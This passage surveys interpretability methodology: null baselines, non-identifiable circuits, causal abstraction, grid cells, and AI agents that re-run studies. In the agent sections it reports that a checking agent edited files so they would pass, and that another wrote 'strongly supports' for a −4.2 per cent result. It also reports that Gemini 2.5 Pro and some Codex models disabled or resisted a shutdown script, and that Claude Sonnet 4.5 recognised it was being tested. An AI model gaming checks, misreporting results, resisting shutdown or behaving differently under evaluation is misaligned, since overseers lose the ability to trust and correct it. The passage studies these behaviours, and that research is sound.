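If the region is active in 70 per cent of the other experiments, the figure is only 0.53, barely better than a guess. Someone makes the same inference if they see Claude's "desperate" vector become active during a coding task and conclude that Claude is desperate. They would need to know how often the vector is active in situations that involve no desperation.

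### Random networks as dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that returns an explanation from a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. One example is convincing labels for sparse autoencoder features in random networks. The paper adds another, in which a BERT with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some components of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, and a probe classified the reviews better than chance.

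Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations. The probe is a harder case, because a random network still passes on information about which words it received, and some words are more common in negative reviews. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on many random networks and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

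With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. In three experiments with 100 random networks each, the random networks were a much harder baseline to beat than guessing.

- For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks.
- For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks.
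- For the latitude and longitude of places, the word vectors of Pythia-160M already gave an R² (the share of variance explained) of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained layers raised it slightly and clearly beat the random ones by the end.

BERT's other layers contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the words themselves, so a probe's score is a poor measure of what those layers have added.

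Such baselines need no retraining, and some take no more compute than a single run of the model. But each one tests a different claim. Randomly rotating the activations, for instance, is a useful check on claims about single neurons but not on a linear probe, which can learn the rotated directions. A trained network can also outperform every random one without having the mechanism a researcher has in mind.

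### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which a finding can fail. The earlier cases include examples of each failure from both theory-first and data-first research.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Theory-first example | Data-first example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result changes with the sample, the random seed or the settings | An arousal axis that moves when the list of emotions changes | Autoencoder features that appear with one seed and not another |
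| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | A linear probe for black and white discs in Othello-GPT | An autoencoder that leaves part of the activations unexplained |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | "Belief" and "outdated record" as readings of one probe | Different sets of directions for one subspace |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | Probe accuracy as evidence that BERT parses | A circle of months as evidence that a model adds by rotating |

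Both approaches are vulnerable to all four, but to different degrees. A data-first search examines thousands of candidates, which makes chance findings more likely. In theory-first work, researchers who misspecify a feature can easily conclude that the model lacks it, as could have happened with Othello-GPT.

According to the paper, non-identifiability is the deepest problem. More data and better statistics reduce estimation error, but they cannot distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions.

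### Many circuits for one behaviour

The paper's smallest example is a network with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Deleting either unit alone leaves the output unchanged, so a circuit with only A, only B, or both reproduces the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between A and B, because they are interchangeable.

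Intervening on the units can distinguish these explanations. If a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas it would output 0 if B alone determined the output. The same test on B rules out A alone, so only the explanation with both units remains. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the candidate explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second" and combine the results.

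They searched in two ways. The first, which they call "what-then-where", starts with an algorithm and looks for a place in the network that behaves like it under swaps, much as theory-first researchers do. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. The second, "where-then-what", starts with a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then interprets it, as data-first researchers do with circuits. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in all.

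As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 for the first strategy and from 38 to 910,000 for the second.

These totals make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations. Someone who only wants to know the algorithm has fewer explanations to rule out. Training a network on up to four tasks at once also reduced the number of explanations, so a language model that has to do many things with the same neurons might be less ambiguous than a network that does one, though this remains unknown. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

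### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

Swapping activations leaves fewer possible explanations in the example with A and B, but this depends on how freely the researcher may choose what to swap. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the map between an algorithm's variables and a network's activations, causal abstraction can match practically any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs never produce identical activations and that every layer can be set to produce any output. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify each input from its activations and replace them with ones that produce the required answer, so the map does the computing and the network only supplies a distinct code for each input.

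The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but Sutter and colleagues also matched an algorithm to networks that could not. They used sentences of the "John and Mary" kind, where the model has to name the person who receives something. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Pythia models with random weights could not complete the sentences, but with a flexible nonlinear map they matched the algorithm on 100 per cent of swaps.

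This confirms in a general form the worry Salhan and Voudouris raised about linguistic hypotheses, but causal abstraction can still be useful. The match broke down when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data, so testing on new kinds of input is an easy way to catch some of these false matches. Linear maps also gave much more sensible results, and in the largest model they approached a perfect match only as the model learned the task.

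Restricting the map to linear functions is reasonable if networks store variables linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can join causally unrelated features into an apparent variable. In one test, such a map made it look as if the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Plain rotations are less flexible, but they missed meaningful representations in harder tasks. Swapping whole activation vectors, as Prakash and colleagues did in the Bob and Carla stories, avoids the problem.

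### Grid cells in networks that navigate

Analysts can also produce the result they expect through choices they make before the analysis starts. The best-documented case comes from neuroscience. A grid cell is a neuron that fires at many places as an animal moves around, and these places form a regular hexagonal pattern. A place cell usually fires around a single location. One theory holds that grid cells serve path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. To test this theory, researchers trained artificial networks to path-integrate and looked inside them for grid cells. This was theory-first work, since the researchers had a specific pattern to look for.

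The early results were less uniform than the theory suggests. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review, notes that the grids in one of the first studies were often square, and that units in a large navigation model may have been no more grid-like than smoothed noise. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) found hexagonal grids only with a low learning rate and strict limits on the size of training updates. It also found grids in a network that had no memory and navigated by sight, so path integration may not be necessary for grids to form.

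Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained thousands of networks with different designs. Almost all learned to path-integrate, but almost none developed grid cells. The exceptions depended on how the network's output encoded position. The output was a set of artificial place cells, and grid cells emerged when each place cell had a peak of activity surrounded by a dip and all had nearly the same width.

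A little mathematics shows why this matters. A peak with a surrounding dip is a narrow bell curve minus a wider one. If their widths are σ₁ and σ₂, the strength of a wave with spatial frequency k in this shape is

exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

The two terms cancel at k = 0 and both vanish at high frequencies, so the strength peaks in between. If σ₁ is 10 centimetres and σ₂² is twice σ₁², the strongest wave repeats about every 53 centimetres. A single bell curve has only the first term, which is largest at k = 0, so it gives no preferred spacing. The researchers had therefore built a preferred spacing into the network's training target before the network learned anything about movement. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the grids were a product of such choices, and added that the grid-like units lacked key properties of real grid cells.

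In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) treat the same dependence as something a good theory should predict. They use the mathematics of pattern formation to work out when hexagonal grids should appear, and find that this depends on both firing rates that cannot go below zero and place cells whose activity dips around their preferred location. They also report that the trained networks fit recordings from real neurons significantly better than hand-designed models.

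In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) questioned the theory's assumptions and argued that the brain's grid cells probably have a different origin. The 2026 review is more favorable to path integration. It explains that objectives for encoding position efficiently can produce hexagonal cells without path integration, but the cells' axes do not line up as they do in the brain until path integration is added.

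Sorscher and colleagues have a good account of when grids form, and it is compatible with the finding that they seldom form otherwise. But the claim that grids arise simply from training a network to path-integrate does not hold up, so the networks are weak evidence that path integration is why brains have them. The claim was confirmation-driven overreach, which was hard to notice as long as papers presented only the settings that worked. Reporting how many networks were trained, and what share of them developed grids, would have exposed it much earlier.

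### What the other remedies cost

Testing a rival hypothesis requires an extra set of inputs. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine training data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes a translation model choose the masculine "el doctor" could then stand for "doctor" or for "male", and only the first would suggest that the model infers gender from profession. A sentence about a man who isn't a doctor can tell the two apart, whereas adding more sentences about male doctors can't. The photograph control served the same purpose in the case of beliefs. However, researchers can only test rivals that somebody has thought of.

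Psychologists adopted pre-registration after many of their findings failed to replicate. Pre-registration would have suited the grid-cell studies, because researchers would have had to choose the place cells' shape before seeing which one produced grids. But it cannot supply a missing hypothesis. Cacioli's registered study of numbers, for example, left periodic structure untested. Pre-registration is also a poor fit for open-ended searches, which are meant to find questions, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its requirements. A data-first team can still pre-register the experiment that tests what it found in its search.

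Lin and Liu (2026) propose in *Position* that papers with causal claims state the assumptions under which the evidence supports the claim, test at least one assumption, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the patch does not switch on a pathway that is normally dormant. None of the ten well-known interpretability papers they examined had a section devoted to such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Half treated a measure such as faithfulness as causal support without distinguishing the two.

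They chose the ten papers deliberately, so these figures are not estimates for the field. Their larger audit of 30 papers is weaker than it looks because the two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, where nobody would expect to find such a section. The coders also agreed only 57 per cent of the time on how much a paper had disclosed. Still, the proposal would require authors to add only a few paragraphs and one test, and critics would know where to look.

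In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to separate five questions that a single result often seems to answer at once.

1. Is the neuron, feature, circuit or population the right thing to study?
2. Does the network use the information it represents?
3. What does the component do, beyond having some effect?
4. How do the components depend on one another?
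5. What stays the same across seeds, models and conditions?

They add that researchers should ask at each stage how much the answer depends on the method of measurement. Their examples show how easy it is to skip a step. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing at once, yet the singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The region affects song, but the immediate disruption comes partly from upsetting other regions downstream, so it does not establish what the silenced region does.

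The mouse brain has a real counterpart to the network with A and B. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in each half of a motor area predicts that movement. If researchers briefly silence one half, its activity soon recovers with help from the other. If they silence both, the activity does not recover before the wait is over. Researchers need both results to see that the halves are coupled and partly redundant. Gathering this kind of evidence takes a lot of work because every step needs its own experiment. Hu and colleagues don't expect one study to answer all five questions, and they have not yet shown that following the scheme leads to fewer false findings.

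### AI agents that re-run studies

Reviewers rarely have time to re-run other people's experiments. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that runs a project's code, tries to reproduce its results and checks whether they extend to new models or data. They tested it on 30 interpretability projects. More than 90 per cent had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80 per cent had at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion that the results did not support.

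These rates do not mean that nine in ten interpretability findings are false. AI agents produced 20 of the 30 projects. A project also failed a check if it failed in any one of three automated runs, and some checks covered minor problems such as repeated code. One of the ten human projects was the code for the lookback experiments of Prakash and colleagues, which included a notebook for the BigToM stories that would not open because of a missing bracket. This error makes the work harder to repeat, but it is not evidence against lookbacks.

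The agent found 67 of the 87 problems human experts identified, and another 51 they had missed. It usually took under half an hour to check an AI-generated project and about an hour for a human one, while the experts averaged 2.2 hours. When it was not allowed to run code, its agreement with the experts fell from over 80 per cent to about 45 per cent. In early runs, however, it sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, although its instructions forbade this.

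In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central claim of each of 16 recent papers, without the paper or its code, and had them design their own tests. Human experts scored the system between 83 and 92 per cent for its use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis. These scores measure how well the agents carried out the work, not the share of claims that held up.

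Telling an agent the claim in advance can also lead it to make the same mistake as theory-first researchers. In one project that Bai and colleagues examined, an AI agent was replicating the well-known circuit for "John and Mary" sentences. The circuit it tested retained −4.2 per cent of the model's performance, meaning it slightly favoured the wrong name. The agent still wrote that the result "strongly supports" the hypothesis, possibly because it had learned the published conclusion in training.

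*Mechanist* also made its own discoveries, including an attention head in Pythia-1B that it describes as handling other people's beliefs. Switching off this head lowered accuracy from 86 to 34 per cent on questions about what someone believes. Switching off random heads had little effect, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. However, the comparison doesn't rule out that the head retrieves whatever the prompt last stated. A question about what an outdated photograph shows would be a better test.

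## What researchers advise about choosing questions and methods

Null models and other controls can expose a false finding, but a researcher may already have worked on it for months. Choosing what to study takes judgement about which questions and methods are worth the effort. Researchers call this judgement research taste. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Olah defines it as roughly the ability to choose good problems. Taste also matters during a project, for instance in deciding which anomalies to pursue. Experienced researchers give conflicting advice about these choices.

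### Looking before measuring

Olah and Jermyn (2024), in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, advise researchers to look closely at rich data before they reduce it to numbers. A mature field has few serious hypotheses, so one measurement can decide between them. Interpretability researchers often don't know which hypotheses to consider, much as a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain the Sun's energy would not have considered nuclear physics.

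Summary statistics can also hide important details. Anscombe's quartet consists of four small datasets with the same mean, standard deviation and correlation, but one scatters around a straight line and another follows a smooth curve. Olah and Jermyn say their group had a similar problem in its work on dictionary learning. A new training method looked promising based on summary statistics, and the researchers did not realize this was misleading until they inspected the features.

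Olah and Jermyn rely on what they call the signal of structure instead of statistical significance. This is a pattern too complex to be noise or a by-product of measurement, so it must reflect something in the object of study. Their example is Robert Hooke's discovery of cells under a microscope, which would have been convincing even if he had looked at hundreds of dull things and not reported them.

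Other sources of the pattern are difficult to rule out. Olah and Jermyn mention saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that a network relies on. Some look highly structured mainly because the original image is. The problem is less obvious with the circle of months, which is clearly not noise but also appears in simple word counts. The hexagonal grids in navigation networks came largely from the training target that researchers had chosen. Striking structure is therefore worth investigating further, but it is a poor reason to accept a particular explanation.

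### Starting from a task

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, has given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team recommends starting from a "North Star", a goal that would help make artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, and picking a "proxy task" that researchers can measure on today's models. It then recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning.

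The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's group subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The vector was just the difference in activations between two prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). The DeepMind team notes that the vector might also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case the steering itself could have caused the bad behaviour. It doubts this happened, but thinks researchers should check.

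Sometimes the simplest method is to read a model's written reasoning and change its prompt, without examining the network's internals. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down when it asked for the next problem. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied. Some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted when given the same clarification, so confusion may not explain the behaviour in every model.

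The team adopted this approach after its disappointing work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It says it learned little in the first six months, when it mainly improved how well SAEs reconstructed activations, and far more once it tested them on tasks. Nanda concludes, much as Peng and colleagues did, that SAEs are better at suggesting unexpected hypotheses than at detecting or steering a known concept. This implies working data-first when looking for new hypotheses and theory-first when the concept is already known.

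The team still allows open-ended exploration, but suggests stopping after about two weeks to look for a task that would validate the results. One reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, so researchers who have to justify their work this way may miss the most important discoveries. The team had already acknowledged in the post that the most important insights might come from undirected exploration, and that its members disagree about the right balance. It still expects the field to do too much curiosity-driven work, because many researchers enjoy that most.

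### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal that DeepMind's team gave up. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he argues that a fix that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning, especially because future AI may be very different from today's models. Someone who understands why a fix works is more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

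Gao also thinks that researchers can measure progress towards full understanding. The circuit researchers found in 2022 for "John and Mary" sentences has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in all. His team can now explain similarly complex behaviours with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it does so by training new models that are easier to interpret, which makes the comparison less direct. He adds that every current method scores zero on the strictest existing measures.

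A commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding is possible even for one question about a model. The commenter argued that to be certain of the answer, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it, which would require understanding the rest of the network too. Gao accepts that the goal may be unattainable but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt.

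*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training an AI assistant to interpret models. In one version, the assistant must compress a model's activations into a short list of concepts that people can inspect, then use those concepts to predict the model's behaviour. Researchers could measure progress by how well it predicts, as DeepMind's team wants, and the assistant would have to learn a great deal about the whole model. People would still need to work out what each concept means, so the labelling problems of SAEs could return.

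### Levels of analysis and whole representations

David Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed explaining the brain at several levels. Vilas and colleagues apply this scheme to how a model recalls that the capital of France is Paris.

1. The computational level defines the problem. Given a subject (France) and a relation (capital), the model has to supply the missing attribute.
2. The algorithmic level gives the steps. The model might boost everything it associates with "France" and everything it associates with "capital", combine the two, and choose the attribute with the highest total.
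3. The next level names the basic operations. One candidate is a key-value memory, in which a key detects a pattern, such as the subject, and a value supplies the associated information.
4. The implementation level locates these operations in the network, for example in the MLPs of the middle layers.

Each level limits what is plausible at the others, and together they lead to specific predictions. In this example, some vectors in an MLP's first matrix should respond strongly to the subject, and the matching vectors in its second matrix should promote that subject's attributes. Vilas and colleagues also advise testing the method on a system whose design is known. A good explanation should also account for failures and distinguish a fact the model never learned from one that a badly worded prompt failed to elicit.

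The scheme works best if a network's algorithm divides into steps that a person can follow. DeepMind's team suspects that networks have some legible structure plus a long tail of messy heuristics, which is close to what researchers found in Othello-GPT. A researcher who expects a neat algorithm may find the legible part and wrongly conclude that it explains everything the network does.

Zou and colleagues start instead with representations of whole concepts, such as honesty. Hendrycks and Hiscott defended this approach soon after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. They thought his hope rested on a flawed assumption. The Sonnet 4.5 result supports this approach, because Lindsey's group needed only a direction for a named concept, not a circuit. But a direction can control behaviour for reasons its name does not suggest. For example,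 the Sonnet vector may include misalignment concepts, and it is disputed whether Claude's "desperate" vector represents an emotion or a situation. Researchers who start from a concept therefore need controls that separate it from the alternatives, as the photograph stories do in the work on false beliefs.

### Predictions from mathematics

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) want to derive predictions from the mathematics of training. They call the theory they hope for "learning mechanics" and compare it to physics, and they compare mechanistic interpretability to biology.

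One of their examples concerns the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights change. Suppose the loss for one weight x is λx²/2, where λ is the curvature. With a learning rate of η, each training step replaces x with

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

If the curvature λ is greater than 2/η, where η is the learning rate, every step overshoots the minimum and lands further away than before. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. In typical networks trained on all their data at every step, the largest curvature rises to about 2/η and stays there. Researchers noticed this pattern before they worked out why the curvature stops rising, and they still don't fully understand why it rises.

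Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, predicted the shape of a representation before they looked for it. They trained transformers on sequences from sources with hidden states. An observer who knows a source's rules can update the probability of each hidden state after every token, and these probabilities are the observer's belief state.

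An invented source has three states, A, B and C. Before each letter, it stays in its current state with probability 0.6 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.2. It then outputs the letter that matches its state with probability 0.8, and each of the other letters with probability 0.1. An observer who starts with no information and sees "a" assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to the three states. Because the source may then move, these become 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24. If the next letter is "b", the observer multiplies them by 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 and rescales them to add up to 1.

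| Letters seen | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| a, b | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| b, b | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| c, b | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.19 |

Each row is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about A, B or C. All sequences that end in "b" lie near the B corner in three clusters, one for each possible letter before the "b". Each cluster splits into three according to the letter before that, and so on. The result is a fractal, a shape that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

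Shai and colleagues recorded the residual stream for every input and position, then looked for a flat projection that matched the predicted beliefs. They found one that closely resembled the fractal. The fractal is a much more demanding prediction than the circumplex, because the theory specifies where every sequence should lie. A closer match also went with lower prediction error. As with any probe, though, a good match shows only that the beliefs can be read from the residual stream.

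The prediction also required knowing the exact rules of the source, and nobody knows those for English. Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data among the field's open problems. They also accept that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, since nobody can write a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats. They want interpretability researchers to supply findings for theorists to explain. One example is the circle of months, which researchers found in language models before others derived it from word statistics.

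### Where the advice agrees

Researchers' advice overlaps more than their arguments suggest. Olah and Jermyn, like DeepMind's team, warn that it is easy to fool oneself, and both groups give examples of misleading numbers from work on SAEs or similar dictionaries. They disagree about the remedy. Olah and Jermyn recommend inspecting the features, while DeepMind's team recommends trying them on a task.

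Nearly everyone also wants researchers to make predictions that could fail. Vilas and colleagues call for severe tests, and Simon and colleagues call for falsifiable quantitative predictions. DeepMind's team counts correctly predicting the effect of an intervention as a proxy task, even if the researcher thought of the prediction only after exploring. Lindsey prefers to follow his curiosity until he understands what is happening, but he also finds objective tasks useful as a final check. They mainly disagree about how long to explore before making a prediction and whether to judge a project by its practical use.

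### Can taste be measured?

To take over safety research, AI systems will have to judge which projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a test of this judgment, built from the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and four researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

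Before the discussions, researchers agreed an estimated 53 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Agreement rose to 68 per cent for revised preferences in which they had strong confidence. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with the two in the other pair, so the rise was not just the result of partners persuading each other. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

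For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences between proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that a human would match the label on 77 per cent of the 92 remaining comparisons. This estimate combines scores from different people, because often no single researcher in the other pair had scored both proposals. Agreement was 83 per cent on the 50 comparisons where one researcher had scored both. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so it may have done little better than guessing.

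The 77 per cent figure applies to clear-cut cases and measures agreement, not whether the preferred projects would have succeeded. Researchers with similar training could share the same mistaken preferences. *TastyBench* instead uses an outcome, how quickly a paper gathers citations, and also finds that leading models predict it badly. Its creators suspect that citations are a flawed measure, and overstated claims can attract many citations.

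A better test would record researchers' predictions before an experiment and compare them with the result. The cases here include a few informal examples. Olah, for instance, correctly predicted that Othello-GPT represents the board linearly. Lindsey and colleagues were wrong about how Claude writes rhymes, but they had chosen an experiment that could reveal the error.
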